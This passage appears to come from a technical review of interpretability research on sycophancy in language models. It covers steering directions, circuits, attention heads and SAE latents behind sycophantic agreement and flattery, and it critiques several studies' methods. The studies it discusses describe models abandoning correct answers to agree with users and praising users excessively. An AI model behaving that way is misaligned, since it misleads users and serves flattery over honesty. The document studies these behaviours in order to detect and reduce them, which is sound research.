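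### Agreement with true claims, agreement with false claims, and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) study three behaviors in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that can work out the correct answer but answers 5 shows *sycophantic agreement*. If the user says 6 and the model answers 6, that is *genuine agreement*. *Sycophantic praise* is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right.

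A model that answers 5 because it can't subtract is not being sycophantic, so the researchers first asked each question without any user opinion and kept the question only if the model passed two tests. The log-probability of the correct answer had to exceed that of the best alternative by at least 1, which makes the correct answer at least about 2.7 times as likely. The model also had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples.

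The questions came from arithmetic and eight sets of simple statements. The researchers crossed the behaviors, so true and false claims each appeared with and without praise. They also included unflattering remarks such as "You are not exceptional" to keep the praise direction from just tracking certain adjectives. For each behavior, they computed a difference-of-averages direction from the activations at the end of the replies.

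In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The praise direction's cosine with either stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The researchers then steered three of the models along each direction. The table shows the percentage-point change in the intended behavior, averaged over layers, and, in parentheses, the largest change in either of the other two behaviors.

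| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

This test is weaker than it looks for the two kinds of agreement. The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer, so the unsteered model accepted nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. They then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. If the model had only one feature for agreeing, raising it would make the model accept more false claims, but the model could hardly accept more true ones. Lowering it would make the model reject more true claims, but it was already rejecting nearly all the false ones. The two behaviors would therefore seem separately controllable even if a single feature controlled both.

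A second test largely avoids this problem. It used questions about common misconceptions, which the researchers did not filter. Qwen3-30B agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its replies and with a true one in 6.2%, so both rates could rise. Adding the sycophantic direction raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 points and agreement with true claims by 0.1. Adding the genuine direction raised them by 0.9 and 2.9 points, respectively. These effects are small, but a single agreement feature would not produce this pattern.

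Two shared features could, however. Suppose the model represents whether it agrees with the user along a direction a, and whether its answer is correct along a perpendicular direction b. If all four combinations are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to a − b and the direction for genuine agreement to a + b. Their cosine is

(|a|² − |b|²) / (|a|² + |b|²).

This is close to 1 in early layers if the model has not yet computed whether the answer is correct, and close to 0 once the two features are equally strong. Steering would also look selective. When the user's claim is false, both parts of a − b push the model to accept it. When the claim is true, one part pushes toward agreement and the other toward a wrong answer, so they tend to cancel. The experiments therefore show that a researcher can change the two kinds of agreement separately, but not that each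 has its own mechanism. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is stronger, because the two had nearly perpendicular directions and neither was a combination of the other's components. But all the praise in these data was excessive by design. The user was presented as a mathematics professor and was called "brilliant" for subtracting 12 from 18. The direction may therefore represent praise of any kind, and a monitor that detects all praise would also flag a model for encouraging a child who had solved the same problem. A later paper, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), counts praise as sycophantic only if it exceeds what the user's contribution and expected ability warrant. By that measure, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's contained sycophantic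 praise.

### Refusal and sycophancy in the same model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they had used for refusal, so the two behaviors can be compared within one network. They split the network at the layer where they measure the *coordinate*, which is an activation's projection onto a behavior's direction. Earlier connections that build up the coordinate form a *reconstruction circuit*, and later connections that carry the effect of steering to the output form a *transmission circuit*.

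They scored each circuit in two ways. If m is the quantity of interest, such as the coordinate or the model's preference for one reply over another, then

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(altered)] / [m(normal) − m(altered)],

necessity = [m(normal) − m(circuit ablated)] / [m(normal) − m(altered)].

In the circuit-only run, the circuit's connections keep their normal values and all other connections take values from an altered run. The circuit-ablated run does the reverse. For transmission, the steered run counts as normal and the unsteered run as altered. The researchers called a circuit faithful if its first score was at least 85%.

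For refusal, they ablated the 3,000 connections that contributed most to the coordinate at layer 15. The mean log-odds of refusal fell from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating random sets of the same size left it above 4.5. They then restored only the refusal coordinate to its normal value at every prompt token, which raised the log-odds to 4.1 and recovered 94.2% of the loss.

The sycophancy experiment compared runs with an instruction to be sycophantic to runs with an instruction not to be. One direction came from the end of the prompt at layer 15, and another came from the average over the response at layer 20. Steering against the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy between the two instructions, steering against the response direction closed 21.0%, and steering against both closed 74.9%.

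The connections that carried steering were few for both behaviors, but those that built up the coordinate were not.

| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission circuit | 8,000 connections, 87% faithful | 2,998 connections, 92% faithful |
| Reconstruction circuit, prompt direction | 699 connections, 99% faithful | 16,451 connections, 101% faithful |
| Reconstruction circuit, response direction | Not tested | 14,656 connections, 77% faithful |

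The researchers tested how much of ordinary sycophancy depends on the response direction by replacing parts of the sycophantic run's layer 20 activations with those from the non-sycophantic run. They measured how much the model preferred a stored sycophantic reply to a stored normal one. Replacing only the response coordinate removed 29.7% of the difference in this preference between the two instructions. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. The remaining fifth presumably reaches later layers through the prompt tokens, which the researchers did not edit.

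One coordinate out of several thousand therefore accounts for more than a third of the effect of the layer's reply activations, but most of the effect comes from outside that coordinate.

The 94.2% for refusal and the 29.7% for sycophancy come from different tests, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which behavior is simpler. In the refusal test, the researchers gave the ablated connections values from a run in which they had removed only the refusal direction. Most of the damage therefore came from losing that direction, and restoring it was likely to repair most of it. In the sycophancy test, the instruction could change any part of the activation. A matching test for refusal would give a harmful request the refusal coordinate of a similar harmless one and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

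The sizes of the reconstruction circuits are easier to compare because the researchers altered only the coordinate in both cases. They still warn against drawing strong conclusions from the counts, since the altered runs differed in other ways.

### What a steering circuit leaves out

A circuit can carry the full effect of steering and still explain little of the ordinary behavior. Suppose a model's sycophancy score is 0.3X + 0.7Z, where X is the response coordinate and Z is everything else that the sycophantic instruction changes. The instruction raises X and Z by 1 each, so the score rises by 1, of which 0.3 comes through X. Adding 3.3 to X alone raises the score by almost the same amount. This steering doesn't change Z, so its whole effect passes through the connections that read X. Those connections would form a perfect transmission circuit for steering, but they carry only 30% of the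 instruction's effect.

Steering can also activate hidden pathways, like the one Grant and colleagues constructed. A transmission circuit starts at the steered layer, so it can't show how the model computes X.

Qwen's sycophancy circuits show the same gap. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu searched for connections that distinguish the two instructions. Ablating the top 50 lowered the judged sycophancy score from 80 to 46, while ablating a random set lowered it only to 72. Yet those 50 connections alone reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate, so some of their effect may bypass it. Ablating a circuit of 9,776 connections lowered the score from 82 to 20, but the model scored only 27 when just that circuit kept its normal values, so the circuit was necessary but not sufficient. Preserving most of the behavior took about 100,000 connections.

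Timing may be part of the reason. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model adopted a user's wrong suggestion on 38% of questions it otherwise answered correctly, but on only 8% when it reasoned in writing first. Its internal preference between the two answers also shifted as it reasoned. A coordinate measured at only one stage would miss some of that shift.

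Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report a larger gap between adding and removing directions. They instructed Gemma-2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the change in behavior. Removing them from an approval-seeking run had less than 1% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents these modes redundantly. That may be true, but zeroing a whole layer is a severe comparison, and they removed the directions only at the last token, so later layers could still get the same information from earlier tokens.

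### A narrower behavior with a smaller circuit

Sycophancy does not always need a broad circuit. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied only cases where a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches its answer after the user says something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They looked for the attention heads responsible by patching each head's output from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it.

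A head could matter in this test just because it helps the model produce an answer. The researchers therefore added a control with no user opinion, in which they swapped the letters of the correct choice and a wrong one. This also changes the model's answer, as it should, because the correct letter is different. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads from layer 17 onward had similar effects in both tests (correlation 0.85), so these heads probably retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Some heads in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion.

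Ablating a few of these early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement but barely changed accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same for open-ended questions, so they do more than copy an answer letter. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", a different set of heads made the original answer less likely and a new one more likely.

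These results are compatible with the broad circuits in Qwen because copying one stated opinion is a much narrower task than following an instruction to be sycophantic in a free-form reply. Such a reply can involve tone and flattery as well as agreement.

### How researchers choose sycophancy features

The simplest way to find an SAE latent for sycophancy is to search the automatic descriptions of latents for words such as "flattery". This depends on accurate descriptions, but they often reflect whatever text was used to label the latents. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, found a latent that fired on long lists of compliments but was labeled "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities", so a keyword search would have missed it.

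A second approach uses the weights of a probe. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on SAE latents to distinguish sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies, then translated its weights back into the coordinates that the feed-forward layers read and write. They fine-tuned only the parameters connected to the roughly 3% of coordinates with the largest weights. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. Selecting the coordinates with an ordinary probe instead of the SAE gave similar results (50%, 54% and 86%). The improvement may therefore come more from the fine-tuning than from the choice of coordinates. Fine-tuning the parameters connected to a random 3% would help test this.

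Choosing heads by the effect of ablating them is closer to a causal test, but a large effect can mean that a head either promotes sycophancy or suppresses it. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) silenced a small set of heads in Gemma-2-2B, and sycophancy rose from 28% to 81% while factual accuracy hardly changed. These heads suppress sycophancy by carrying a signal that a statement is wrong, whereas the early heads in Llama promote it. Ranking heads by the size of the effect would put both kinds at the top, and without the letter-swapping control it would also include heads that retrieve any answer.

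Bohacek and colleagues instead looked for latents that track the degree of sycophancy. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for a neutral reply, then had it rewrite the reply in three increasingly sycophantic steps and three decreasingly sycophantic ones, giving seven levels in total. They kept a latent if its average activation never fell from one level to the next, moving away from neutral in either direction.

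They reason that a latent that rises steadily with the behavior is more likely to be a cause than an incidental correlate. But an incidental correlate can rise steadily too, as X₂ does in version A of the running example. The criterion is also fairly easy to meet. At the layer they used, about 32% of the ordinary activation dimensions had averages that rose or fell steadily across the levels.

Steering offers some evidence that the selected latents matter. Setting them to zero gave a sycophancy score of 0.33 on 50 scenarios, the same as the best system prompt, compared with 0.47 for latents chosen from a simple contrast. However, 0.33 was the best score among the method's ten versions, and the other nine scored between 0.37 and 0.48.

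### Flattery, politeness and positive sentiment

Rewriting a reply to be more sycophantic also tends to make it warmer, so the selected latents might track tone. Bohacek and colleagues tested this by having a language model rate every reply for seven traits. They correlated each rating with the total activation of the selected latents and, as a baseline, with the total activation of random sets of latents of the same size.

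| Trait | Correlation with selected latents | Average correlation with random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Over-eagerness | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Submissive language | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Conforming to the user's beliefs | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Failing to correct the user | 0.03 | 0.06 |

They conclude that the latents track sycophancy and not surface confounds. The test can't support this, because it counts politeness and positive sentiment as parts of sycophancy. If positive sentiment is a possible confound, a correlation of 0.69 with it is a reason for concern. Comparing the selected latents with random ones can't rule out this confound either. The comparison shows that the selected latents are unusually closely associated with positive sentiment, but not whether they carry any information beyond it.

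The data could hardly separate flattery from positive sentiment, because their average ratings across the seven levels have a correlation of 0.99. To tell them apart, the researchers would need crossed examples, such as warm replies that correct the user and cold replies that give in. Politeness is a less likely explanation, since it peaked at the neutral level and had almost disappeared from the most sycophantic replies.

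The last two rows of the table suggest that the method found features for flattery, not for agreement. This is because the rewriting raised flattery from 1.2 to 4.0 on a four-point scale between the neutral and most sycophantic levels, while conformity to the user's beliefs fell from 1.6 to 1.0. Failure to correct the user was rare at every level, so no latent could have tracked it well. A developer who removed these latents might get a model that stops flattering users with titles like "Most Illustrious Leader" but still accepts their mistakes.

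### Addressivity

A feature further upstream may affect both agreement and flattery. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) studies *addressivity*, the property of being directed at someone. A base model mostly continues a text, while a chat model replies to a person. Sun and colleagues suspected that assistant training, which rewards satisfying that person, links recognizing an addressee to sycophancy.

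They looked for SAE latents that respond to three signs of an addressee: the model's own chat format, an instruction to respond to someone instead of continuing a text, and a claim in the first person ("I think") instead of one attributed to a friend. For each sign, they chose the latent with the largest difference in average activation between matched inputs. Removing these latents' directions from the network usually made it worse at identifying whom a speaker in a group conversation was addressing.

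Steering with the latents changed sycophancy in the expected direction in 58 of 60 tests on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B and 54 of 60 on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. Random latents had no such effect. In the base models, only 4 of 64 tests gave a significant change in the expected direction. But this comparison favors the chat models because the researchers often steered them much more strongly. For the instruction to respond, for example, they added the latent at a strength of 70 in Gemma's chat model and 7 in its base model.

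A second experiment steered the same latent in the chat and base versions of each model. When the models judged personal conflicts in which other people had found the user at fault, steering raised the rate of siding with the user by 36.8 points in Llama's chat model and 19.8 in its base model. For Gemma, the increases were 7.8 and 0.5. Assistant training therefore seems to strengthen the link, but in Llama some of it may exist before that training.

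To test whether addressivity acts through a later sycophancy feature, the researchers set the addressivity latent to zero and measured a sycophancy latent in a later layer. They had chosen the sycophancy latent from the difference between sycophantic and other replies, and then by the effect of ablating it. On the personal conflicts, its activation fell by 74% in Gemma's chat model and by 100% in Llama's. On factual questions, it fell by 98% in Llama but rose by 11% in Gemma. The researchers chose the order of the two features by searching only layers after the addressivity latent, but the edit did cause the drops in activation.

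Sun and colleagues also trained Gemma-2 models with "John" in place of "user" in the chat format. The models were about as sycophantic toward five other names, which suggests their sycophancy isn't specific to one addressee. The result doesn't show that the presence of an addressee matters, because every name tested marked an addressee.

Changing addressivity changes sycophancy in the chat models, so it is one of the causes. If its effect runs through the later sycophancy latent, as X₂'s runs through X₁ in version B, a conditional score that includes both latents would miss it. Addressivity can help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But it can't by itself explain why a model gives in to one user and not to another in the same format, because a chat model has an addressee whenever it talks to a user, including when it corrects them. It is also unclear whether the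 effect is specific to sycophancy. The main factual test counted only changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, so the steered models might also have become more willing to abandon wrong answers. In that case, the latent would affect deference in general, including deference to users who are right.
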